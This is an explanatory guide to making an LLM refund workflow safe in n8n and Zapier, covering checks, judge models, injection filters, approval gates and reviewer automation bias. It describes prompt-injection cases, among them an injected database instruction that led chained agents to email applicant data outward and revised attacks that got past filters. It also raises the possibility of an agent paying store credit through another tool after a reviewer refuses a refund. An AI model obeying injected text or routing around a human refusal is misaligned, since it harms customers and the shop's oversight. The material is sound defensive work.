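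A trusted record is data that neither the customer nor the model wrote, such as the orders in the shop's own system. Comparing the model's output with it shows whether the order exists, what the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded it. This is the strongest ordinary rule, but it can't test anything the record leaves out, such as whether the kettle leaks.

### Limits, drafts and delays

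Limits reduce the size of a loss without identifying the error. A cap of $200 per refund stops a single large mistake but allows many small ones, so the shop also needs a limit on the number of refunds. At a thousand requests a month, or about 33 a day, a limit of 60 refunds a day would leave room for busy days. If every order cost $48, the shop could lose at most $2,880 in a day. However, an attacker who uses up the daily limit also blocks refunds to honest customers.

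A daily limit needs a counter outside the run, because each run starts with no data from the others. If the workflow keeps the counter in a spreadsheet, two simultaneous runs can both read a count one below the limit and both pay, which exceeds it. A limit enforced by the payment service avoids this, if the service offers one.

A workflow can save a draft instead of taking the action itself. The Gmail template that Tang and colleagues describe does this with replies, and the shop could do the same with payments by adding each refund to a list for staff to pay. Saving a draft doesn't detect mistakes, so someone still has to notice them. Tang and colleagues suggest measuring how much people change drafts before sending them, which the shop could use to see how often the model's replies need correction.

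With a cancellable delay, the workflow announces an action, waits, and then carries it out unless someone objects, whereas an approval gate does nothing until a person agrees. A delay therefore suits actions that are usually right, but it helps only if the announcement reaches someone with a reason to object. Suppose a customer writes in about order 20417 and the workflow is about to refund order 20471 by mistake. The buyer of order 20471 has little reason to object, but the customer who wrote in does, so the message should go to that customer and state the order number. After the wait, the workflow should check the order again, because staff may have refunded it in the meantime.

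### The refund workflow as a set of rules

The shop could put these rules between the extraction step and the payment:

1. The category is "refund".
2. The order number has five digits, and the sum is a number above zero.
3. The order number appears in the email.
4. The order exists, is under 30 days old and has no earlier refund.
5. The sum claimed is within a cent of the sum paid.
6. The sender's address matches the address on the order.
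7. The refund is no more than $200, and the shop has paid fewer than 60 refunds that day.

Messages in other categories follow their own branches, and an order that is too old gets the usual refusal. Every other failure goes to staff, because the model may be at fault rather than the customer.

The table shows three wrong answers from the model. In each case, the email is a refund request for order 20417, a kettle that cost $48.00. In the second, the customer also mentions $6.00 for postage.

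| Rule | Malformed answer | Wrong sum | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | "It is order 20417", 48.00 | 20417, 54.00 | 20471, 48.00 |
| 2. Form | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Number in the email | Not reached | Passes | **Fails** |
| 4. Order | Not reached | Passes | Would pass |
| 5. Sum | Not reached | **Fails** | Would pass |
| 6. Sender | Not reached | Not reached | Would fail |

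The wrong order is the dangerous case because it also meets the shop's original three conditions, so only the comparisons with the email and the sender's address prevent the refund.

Some errors pass all seven rules. Suppose a customer bought two $48.00 kettles in separate orders, emails the shop both order numbers and explains that the second kettle leaks. If the model extracts the first number, the customer receives the right sum, but the shop marks the wrong order as refunded. If the first kettle breaks a week later, rule 4 blocks a valid claim. The shop could send every email with two order numbers to staff.

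Stricter rules send more requests to staff. If one honest customer in 20 writes from an address other than the one on the order, rule 6 alone sends staff 50 requests a month.

### The invoice workflow

The invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues examined, number 7773 in n8n's public library, has more checks than most. Its creator, Han, in *Automated Invoice Payment Tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB*, explains the matching rules. The workflow runs as follows:

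1. Someone uploads an invoice to the chat application Slack. Text recognition software converts the image or document into text.
2. A Claude model extracts fields such as the invoice number, supplier, currency and amounts.
3. Code repairs the output. It removes formatting marks around the answer, finds the block of named fields and puts the numbers into a standard format.
4. Code searches for duplicates among the uploaded invoices and sends those it drops to an archive.
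5. The workflow looks for the invoice in a database kept in Notion, an application for notes and records. It matches by invoice number, with currency and supplier as optional extra tests, and otherwise falls back on the total and the dates.
6. The comparison sets the next_action field, and a branch follows it. The run may create a new record, add a payment to an existing one or mark it as paid. Currency mismatches, overpayments and ambiguous matches go to a person.

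The repair step keeps a stray formatting mark from stopping the run, the duplicate search keeps one invoice from becoming two records, and the last branch keeps doubtful payments out of the accounts. None of these checks compares the extracted values with the original invoice.

Suppose an invoice shows a subtotal of $1,400.00, tax of $80.00 and a total of $1,480.00, and the text recognition software misreads the subtotal as $1,100.00. The model doesn't receive the image, so it accurately copies the wrong subtotal. The repair step finds a valid amount. The invoice is new, so there is no duplicate and no record to compare it with. The workflow creates a record, and the database calculates a total of $1,180.00.

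The workflow now checks later payments against that record. If the company pays the $1,480.00 printed on the invoice, the receipt looks like a $300.00 overpayment and the workflow sends it to a person, so the error is caught late. If a bookkeeper pays the amount in the database, the receipt matches the record and the workflow reports nothing, so the error goes unnoticed until the supplier complains.

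A builder could catch this error by comparing the calculated total with the printed one, but the two might also match on an invoice from the wrong supplier. A better safeguard is to check the invoice against a purchase order, a record of what the company agreed to buy, made before the invoice arrived. The refund workflow already has a similar record, the order, which exists before the customer writes.

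### A second model as judge

Tang and colleagues conclude that checking the extraction against its source takes either a person or a model acting as a judge. The judge receives the original material and the first model's output and checks whether they match. For the invoice, it would need the image itself. If it received only the recognised text, it would find $1,100.00 there and approve that amount.

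A judge model can test things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a reply promises the customer anything besides the refund, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose the extraction step makes 20 errors in 1,000 requests, and the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 3% of the correct answers. It would flag 16 errors and about 29 correct answers, and miss four errors. It would miss more if both models misread the same emails.

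The judge has to read the customer's email, so injected text can influence it too. The shop should therefore let the judge stop a refund but never approve one that a fixed rule has rejected.

### Guardrail steps on n8n and Zapier

Both platforms offer ready-made steps that screen text. n8n's *Guardrails* describes a step with two modes. The first checks a text and sends it down a Pass or a Fail branch. A builder can use the second to replace items such as phone numbers, card numbers, web links and secret keys with placeholders before a model reads the text.

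Some of the checks in the first mode look for keywords, links outside an approved list or patterns that the builder defines. Others send the text to a chat model that the builder connects. One of these looks for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety measures), another looks for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and a third tests whether the text stays on a permitted topic. In the Custom check, the builder writes the question, so the check works as a model judge.

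n8n defines the threshold for its model-based checks as the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the model must reach before the step flags a text. With a higher threshold, the step therefore flags fewer messages and lets more attacks through. The documentation for the jailbreak check could mislead builders because it describes a higher threshold as "stricter".

Zapier calls its version AI Guardrails. Amazon Comprehend, a language-processing service, looks for personal information and rates sentiment, and a language model on Amazon Bedrock looks for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Both can check for toxic language. The personal-information check covers more than 30 types of data, but only in English and Spanish. According to Zapier, builders can set some of the checks to raise an error when they detect something. In the refund workflow, sending the case to staff would be better, because a run that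 stops with an error leaves the customer without a reply.

A check for injected instructions has to come before the first model step, while a check on a reply belongs just before the email goes out. A fixed step in a Zap always runs. In Zapier's older agent product, however, AI Guardrails is a tool that the agent uses when its instructions call for it, so the model decides whether the check happens.

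A privacy check creates another copy of the private data. According to Zapier's setup page for AI Guardrails, the checked text stays in Zapier's logs for seven days and in the customer's run history for 29 to 69 days, although Zapier states in its overview that AI Guardrails retains nothing.

Neither company publishes error rates for these steps. Zapier warns that its checks can miss attacks and flag harmless text, and recommends adding other validation and human review. Even a perfect step of this kind would miss the refund for order 20471, because the text contains nothing toxic or suspicious. A check for personal information also cannot determine whether an address in a reply belongs to the recipient.

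### How well do injection filters work?

Tests of similar filters give some idea of what to expect. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. They first used a standard set of injected texts, then texts that a program revised over six rounds, knowing only which attempts had worked.

| Filter, protecting GPT-4o-mini | Standard attacks that succeeded | Revised attacks that succeeded |
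|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer models resist attacks better. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Even without a defence, the standard attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, so a low success rate on that model is little evidence that the filter works. The results still show that a filter's score on known attacks can greatly overstate its protection.

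PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agents needed, so the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by a quarter to a half. In the shop's case, the filters could remove the sentence with the order number.

The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In those cases, revised attacks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the whole task. An agent told to handle whatever arrives in the refund inbox is close to the first situation. Injected text can pass for an ordinary request there, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to flag.

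### Designs that limit what injected text can do

Other defences restrict what can happen if a model follows injected text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that work towards this, each of which gives up some flexibility.

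| Design | In the refund workflow | Cost in usefulness | Possible with ordinary steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a short list of actions and doesn't see the results | Requests nobody foresaw need staff | Yes |
| Plan, then execute | The steps are fixed before a model reads the email | The run can't change course | Yes, if the builder writes the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each attachment and returns yes or no | Works only if each attachment makes sense alone | Yes |
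| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the email, and a model with tools never sees it | The model with tools can't reason about the email | Partly |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a program before anything reads the email | Same, and the program must foresee every case | Needs custom software |
| Context minimisation | The step that writes the reply doesn't see the email | The reply can't respond to details | Yes |

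In the original plan-then-execute design, a trusted user gives an instruction and the model plans the steps before it reads anything else. A refund inbox has no trusted user, because the request and the untrusted text arrive in the same email. The builder has to supply the plan instead, as in an ordinary workflow. The version with three model steps therefore already has the protection of a fixed plan, but the agent version does not. A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that move through it, so an email can still affect which order number reaches the refund step.

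Context minimisation would protect the reply in the three-step version with little loss of usefulness. If the last model step received only the outcome, the payment reference and a reason from a fixed list, the reply could still mention a leaking product but couldn't answer a question the customer asked in passing.

#### Numbers and fixed choices

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, is hard to use when the decision depends on what the email says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the design. The model without tools may pass on numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list, but not free text, which, unlike a number between 0 and 10, could contain an instruction.

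Three agents used this design. A shopping agent received each product review as two scores, a calendar agent received meeting times from a fixed set of slots, and a programming agent received the type and location of a bug.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, restricted design | Successful attacks, ordinary design | Successful attacks, restricted design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
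| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The researchers used only one injected text for each agent, so the zeros are weak evidence on their own. The stronger argument is that the design's fields have no room for an instruction. How well the agents still worked depended on how much of the task fit into those fields. Meeting times fit easily, but a bug report loses much of its explanation. Refund requests seem closer to meeting times, since the shop needs an order number, a sum and a reason.

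A builder can set this up on either platform with a model step, structured output and a fixed check before the agent step. The check matters because a text field named "reason" can hold a paragraph of instructions. It should accept only a reason from a set list and a five-digit order number. The agent step must not receive the email through any other field, and its lookup tool must not return free text that a customer wrote, such as delivery instructions.

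Jacob and colleagues point out that their design doesn't prevent deception. An email can still lead the first model to report a false reason or someone else's order number in the correct format, so the shop still needs to check the model's output against its order record and the sender's address.

#### Stricter systems and chained agents

CaMeL, a research system, takes the code-then-execute design further. One model writes a program from the user's instructions, a second model without tools processes the outside text, and separate software tracks where each value came from and checks this before every tool call. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Two other systems, Progent and DRIFT, limit an agent's tool calls to those the user's request requires. Progent lowered task completion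 by at most 7 percentage points, whereas DRIFT lowered it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The shop can't build CaMeL from ordinary workflow steps, but a fixed path already gives it much of the benefit.

These protections can fail when one agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent put its summary into the message telling the third agent what to do. The third agent treated the whole message as instructions and also sent the email.

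The proposed remedy passes instructions and outside data between agents separately. Across the tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually and 0.0% with the new method. Individual protection stopped nearly all the attacks tested, but an attacker who knows about the gap could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

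The same gap can occur in n8n when one agent calls a workflow that contains another agent and passes it a written summary instead of predefined fields.

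## How does an approval gate work, and where is it placed?

An approval gate pauses the run before the refund payment until someone approves, changes or refuses it. The reviewer can catch wrong refunds that pass every automatic check. For example, if a customer has bought two $48.00 kettles in separate orders, the model may pick the wrong order, but a person who reads the email can tell which kettle leaks.

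### One refund through a gate

Suppose the customer bought one kettle on order 20417 and the other on order 20533, and writes that the second one leaks. The model extracts 20417. The email contains two order numbers, so the workflow sends the request to a gate.

1. The run reaches the gate with a proposed payment: order 20417, $48.00.
2. The platform saves the run's data and stops. According to n8n's *Wait*, n8n moves the data to its database and reloads it when the run resumes. Zapier gives the run the status "Needs review" and holds the later steps.
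3. The platform notifies a reviewer, for example by email or in Slack.
4. The reviewer opens the request and compares the proposed payment with the customer's email.
5. The reviewer approves, refuses or, if the gate allows it, changes the order number to 20533.
6. The run resumes with the answer. It pays, takes another branch or ends.

A waiting run is unfinished, so deleting it while clearing the run log stops it permanently and removes its record, according to Zapier's *Review run statuses in Zaps*. The customer would then get neither a refund nor a reply.

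The saved data can also go out of date while the reviewer decides, so after the approval the workflow should check again for an earlier refund, as it would after a cancellable delay. It shouldn't recalculate the order's age, or a customer who wrote on day 29 would lose the refund because the shop was slow to decide.

### Gates in Zapier

Zapier's built-in tool for this, Human in the Loop, has two actions that pause a run. Request Approval asks for a decision on data the workflow already has, while Collect Data asks for data it lacks.

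In Request Approval, the builder writes a message and chooses which fields the reviewer sees. The shop should include the customer's full email, because a refund for the wrong kettle would look normal if the request showed only the order number and the sum.

The builder also decides whether the reviewer can edit the fields. According to Zapier, an edited value appears as a new field whose name begins with "Edited Content". If the refund step still uses the model's original field, it will refund order 20417 even though the reviewer corrected the number. The shop should test one approval with an edit and one without.

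Collect Data is useful when a request has no order number. The reviewer can look up the customer and type the number into a field that accepts only certain kinds of data. The builder can mark the field as required, but Zapier also gives the reviewer a Skip button, which sends no response and lets the run continue. The workflow therefore needs a branch for skipped requests.

Zapier can send review notifications by email, to Slack or to a second Zap, which can pass them to any other connected application. To respond, a reviewer needs a Zapier account and access to the Zap. On the Pro plan, builders can send requests only to themselves, so a shop on that plan can pause a refund for review but can't assign the review to a second person. On Team and Enterprise plans, the builder can name several reviewers, and one of them completes the review.

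Zapier also has a separate approval action for Slack. According to *Human-guided AI* (Kotob, 2025), the builder lists who may answer, and anyone else who clicks sees a message that they aren't allowed to. The run resumes with the decision and the ID of the person who made it.

When a reviewer refuses a request in Human in the Loop, the run stops or continues, depending on the builder's setting. If it continues, the gate step still gets the status "Success", according to Zapier's *Special step run statuses in Human in the Loop actions*. The refusal is recorded only in the step's data, so a filter or branch before the refund has to check that the Decision field contains "approved", or the shop will pay refunds that its staff refused.

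In *Human in the loop approval not working as expected* (AbnerC, 2026), a Zapier user describes a test in which a refused request seemed to take the approved path, despite a rule meant to prevent this. Zapier's support team later found that the run had processed the refusal correctly, and a community manager suggested that the status had been slow to update. The post is weak evidence of a fault, but builders still have a reason to try a refusal in a live run, because testing the step in the editor creates sample values and sends no request to a reviewer.

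### Gates between steps in n8n

In n8n, the steps that send messages through Slack, Gmail, Microsoft Teams and similar services can also wait for a reply. The builder writes the message and n8n adds the buttons. The builder can instead ask for free text or a completed form, so the shop could let the reviewer choose between the two order numbers.

A reviewer can refuse by accident in n8n's own chat window. By default, people can type a message instead of clicking a button. n8n's *Chat* states that the platform treats a typed message as disapproval, so an employee who types "yes, go ahead" refuses the refund. The Block User Input setting limits the reviewer to the buttons.

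n8n's standard Slack buttons are links that open a page in the browser. Nobody can alter a link to change its action, but anyone who has the link can use it, and n8n's *Approvals* acknowledges that the platform can't tell who clicked. If the reviewer forwards the message to a supplier, the supplier can approve the refund. Elastic, whose own workflow software sends similar links, advises against using them for actions that are destructive or hard to reverse.

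n8n is introducing Slack buttons that record who answered and can restrict approval to named people. If the builder leaves the list of approvers empty, everyone who can see the message can still approve. The feature is in preview, and n8n advises against relying on it in production.

Software, not just a person, can click an approval link. Atlassian's *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks* reports that email security scanners had opened the links in approval messages, which approved or declined requests without human involvement. In March 2025, n8n changed its code to ignore such visits (*Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit*, 2025). The change identifies a bot by how the visiting program describes itself, so it would not have recognised a scanner that presented itself as an ordinary browser.

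### A gate on a single tool

When an agent step chooses its own actions, the builder doesn't know in advance whether or when it will issue a refund, so it is hard to place a gate at a fixed point in the workflow. n8n lets the builder attach the gate to a tool instead. In *Production AI Playbook*, a series of n8n templates, Sarvia does this for an agent that sends contracts. The tool that sends them waits for approval, while low-risk tools can run without it.

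n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes what happens each time the model calls a gated tool. n8n pauses the run and sends the reviewer the tool's name and the inputs the model has chosen. If the reviewer approves, n8n runs the tool with exactly those inputs. If the reviewer refuses, n8n cancels the call and notifies the model.

The builder should add any fixed values to the reviewer's message, because n8n's variable for the inputs covers only the fields that the model fills in. If the shop has fixed the order number and the amount to defend against injected text, and the model writes only the reason, a message built from that variable might read "Refund: leaking kettle". The reviewer would then be approving a payment without seeing the amount.

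| | Zapier's Request Approval | n8n gate between steps | n8n gate on a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | Fields the builder chose | A message the builder wrote | The tool and the inputs the model filled in, plus anything the builder adds |
| Can the reviewer correct a value? | Yes, if the builder allows edits | Yes, if the builder uses a form | No, only approve or refuse |
| What happens after a refusal | The run stops or continues, as the builder chose | The run continues, and a branch has to handle the refusal | The tool doesn't run, and the model continues |

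An approval gate on a tool runs before any of the tool's own steps. In the safer version of the shop's agent, the refund tool is a workflow that looks up the order and checks the three refund conditions. A reviewer at that tool's gate decides without the order record, and may approve a refund that the tool then rejects. A gate inside the tool's workflow, after the checks, would give the reviewer more information, but n8n's chat step doesn't work there. The shop could instead look up the order before the agent step and include the record in the approval message.

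n8n also lets builders give an agent the chat step as a tool, so that the model can ask a person a question. That is useful for an unclear request, but the model decides whether to ask, so it can also pay without asking. A gate on the refund tool applies to every call.

### What the agent does after a refusal

An agent step continues after a reviewer refuses a tool call. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call and chooses what to do next. It might tell the customer that the shop has declined the refund, ask for a photograph of the kettle or call the refund tool again with the other order number. The shop wants the last of these in the two-kettle case, but the refuse button gave the reviewer no way to tell the model that, so the model may propose order 20417 again.

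n8n therefore asks builders to explain the gate in the system message, which should list the tools that need approval, what a refusal means and how the model should respond to one. For the shop, a suitable instruction would be to make no second request for the same order and to tell the customer that an employee will reply.

The model may not follow that instruction. The gate still blocks the refund tool, but not other tools with a similar effect. If the agent can also issue store credit or send requests directly to the payment service, it could compensate the customer that way after the refusal, so the shop has to gate each tool that can move money. An ungated reply tool is a smaller problem, because the model could tell the customer that a refund is coming after the reviewer refused it.

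### The gate has to come before the harm

An approval gate can stop only the steps that come after it. Suppose the refund workflow pays the customer first, then writes a reply and asks an employee to approve it. The employee may notice that the reply mentions the wrong kettle and stop the email, but the workflow has already paid the refund.

This mistake is easy to make because approving text is the most familiar kind of approval. In one of Sarvia's templates, an agent drafts an answer to a customer and a reviewer approves or declines it. This review covers the whole risk for a support team that only answers questions, but it doesn't cover the payment in the refund workflow.

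Approving a model's summary of a payment is a weaker check than approving the payment itself. If the summary says "Refund the customer for the faulty kettle", the reviewer can't tell from it whether the refund step will use the right order number. Injected text in the customer's email could also influence the summary. The approval request should show the exact order number, sum and destination, taken from the same fields that the refund step will use, along with the original email.

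Nothing should change those values after the approval. If a model step between the gate and the payment rewrites the data, the shop pays a different refund from the one the reviewer approved. Replaying a whole run also requires a new approval, because the model may extract a different order number the second time. Zapier makes reviewers repeat every review when someone replays a full run.

### Which actions need a gate

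n8n, in its guide to human oversight, recommends a gate when an output reaches people outside the organisation, when an action changes live data or other systems, when a mistake would cost more than the builder is prepared to lose, and when rules require one. It advises builders to skip the gate when they can easily reverse the action or when the output is for internal use and little depends on it. The guide doesn't list personal data as a separate criterion, but it should count as one, because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it.

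Applied to the shop, these criteria give different answers for different actions.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo, if the data stays inside the shop | No |
| Save a draft reply | Yes, by deleting it | No, since an employee has to send it |
| Send a fixed confirmation to the buyer | No, but its wording can't vary | No |
| Send a reply written by a model that has read the order record | No | Yes, or remove the record from the prompt |
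| Refund the card that paid | Only if the recipient cooperates | When a check fails or the sum is large |
| Refund to a new bank account | Probably not | Always |

A gate doesn't have to apply to every run. In an example from Zapier's *Human in the Loop*, a shop worried about fraud sends only orders above $10,000 to a reviewer. A limit by amount is simple, but if the refund workflow required approval only above $100, no kettle refund would reach a person, including the one for the wrong order. The workflow should also send a refund of any amount to a reviewer when its automatic checks find a warning sign, such as two order numbers in one email or a sender whose address doesn't match the order.

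n8n's guide also suggests sending a case to a person when the model's confidence score is low. The same guide notes that models are confident even when they are wrong, and those are the cases that such a gate would miss. A mismatch between the email and the order record is a better signal because it doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own answer.

The invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues examined posts a message in Slack when it reaches an ambiguous case, then waits for a reviewer to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. The two approval options are useful because a single "approve" wouldn't specify which record the workflow should write.

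An approval gate can expose personal data. If a request includes a customer's email, address and order history, everyone in the Slack channel where n8n posts it can see them. n8n notes that its list of approvers limits who can answer but not who can see the message, and recommends a private channel or direct message for sensitive requests.

### What should happen if nobody answers

A reviewer may be ill, or the notification may land in a spam folder. n8n's template 13849, also by Sarvia, treats silence as a separate outcome. Someone submits a text through a form and chooses Slack or email for the review. An agent improves the text, and n8n sends it to the reviewer with two buttons and a time limit. The run then takes one of three branches:

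- Approved: the workflow publishes the text.
- Rejected: the workflow handles the rejection and doesn't publish.
- Timed out: the workflow emails a manager.

The third branch needs an explicit rule because, according to n8n, the run resumes with no approval data when the time limit expires. If the shop's branch pays "unless the reviewer refused", it will pay even when the reviewer doesn't answer. Paying only when the answer is "approved" prevents this. The two rules give the same result in any test where the reviewer answers.

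Other products differ in what they do when no one responds to an approval request. In Zapier, the builder must choose whether the run continues without a response or ends. Red Hat's automation software treats an expired request as denied, but requests have no time limit by default, according to Red Hat's *Configure nodes in workflow visualizer*. Temporal makes software for long-running processes, and its example *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels the proposed action if the reviewer refuses it or doesn't respond in time.

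For a refund, not paying is the safer default, since the shop can still pay tomorrow but may not get a wrong payment back. But if the run simply ended, the customer would hear nothing and no employee would know that the request had lapsed. n8n's guide suggests escalating to a manager in workflows that deal with customers, and "don't send" for internal ones. The shop could combine the two by withholding the payment, telling the customer that the request needs more time, and sending a second person a new approval request with its own time limit. If an email only informs a manager, as in the template, the decision has to be made outside the run.

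When nobody answers an approval request, it is sometimes safer for the workflow to act than to wait. If a workflow detects that someone has stolen the payment key and asks for permission to cancel it, the thief can keep using the key until someone replies. Cancelling the key is the better default because staff can create a new one.

n8n's guide suggests time limits of two to four hours for operational approvals and 24 hours for strategic ones. With a four-hour limit, a request that arrives at seven on a Friday evening expires before anyone is back at work. The shop would need to count only working hours or extend the limit to several days over weekends.

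### How often builders add a gate

Gates are rare in the 6,003 n8n templates that Tang and colleagues analysed.

| What lies between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human gate on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Workflow logic on at least one path, but no human gate | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The search found no outside action after the model | 1,363 | 22.71% |
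| The search found no model step to trace | 372 | 6.20% |

A workflow without an outside action has little need for an approval gate. Of the 4,268 templates in which the model's output reaches an outside action, 3.9% have a gate.

To find the gates, the researchers' software started at each model and followed the workflow's connections for up to six steps, looking for an action such as sending an email. It counted a step along the way as human control if the step was a type made for approvals or contained a phrase such as "wait for approval" or "review and approve". Words like "review" or "confirm" alone were not enough, because they often describe the content of a task, such as drafting product reviews.

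This strict rule avoids false matches but can miss real gates. A Slack step that waits for an answer might contain none of the listed phrases, and the search misses any gate more than six steps after the model. A larger gap may come from agents' tools, which attach to the agent through a separate kind of connection. The software followed the main path of a run, so the count may omit some actions that agents take through tools and some gates on those tools.

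Another rule has the opposite effect, counting a whole workflow as gated if any path from a model to an action passes through a gate. A refund workflow that required approval for the reply but not for the payment would therefore be among the 167.

The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the software had traced their paths correctly. That sample is too small to measure how many gated workflows the software misses, because at a rate of 2.78%, a set of 200 would typically contain only five or six.

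A missing gate isn't necessarily a fault either. Outside actions in the study include adding a row to a spreadsheet or posting to a team's own channel, where a mistake does little harm. In the Gmail template that saves replies as drafts, a person controls what goes out even though the workflow never pauses. A business that copies a public template may also add a gate before connecting it to a payment account. The worrying templates are those that pay, delete or send to strangers without a gate, but the study doesn't count them separately.

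## How well do reviewers catch errors, and when is review worth its cost?

An approval gate prevents a wrong refund only if the reviewer notices the error. Suppose an employee has to approve all 1,000 of the shop's requests each month, and the model handles about 94% of them correctly. After a few hundred good proposals, reading every email closely seems like wasted effort, and the employee starts to click "approve" on sight. The wrong refunds still go out, but now the employee who approved them gets the blame. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) write in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that the usual practice of listing an agent's steps for people to check creates "an illusion of accountability".

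Research much older than language models supports the worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An employee makes the first kind of error by approving a refund on order 20471 when the email says 20417, and the second by overlooking another order number because the approval request didn't mention it.

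*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the problem to how people divide their attention. If that is right, telling the shop's employee to be more careful won't help for long.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after clicking "approve" over and over. Automation bias doesn't depend on repetition, so it can affect even the first decision of the day.

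### What reviewers caught in experiments

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask for approval before it runs a command. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why that check was replacing manual approval as the default.

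The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, which may matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing work close to their real jobs found weaker effects or none.

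Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

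Training didn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

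In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with the help of AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. They must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. In 29 other assessments, the advice corrected a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the errors larger.

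People checking an agent's finished work also miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, about 39%. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

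*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an approval gate. Eighty volunteers, each using one of four displays, approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoice rows. The recipient and the file name looked fine.

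| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instruction and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

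Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Half the proposals were bad, far more than a reviewer would normally see, so the volunteers may have been unusually suspicious.

The objection therefore holds for one kind of gate, where reviewers face a long series of near-identical requests and have little to check them against. Review can still be useful, since people with the relevant facts in front of them stopped at least two-thirds of the bad actions.

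### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many of them click by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because a user who reads every request carefully would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless.

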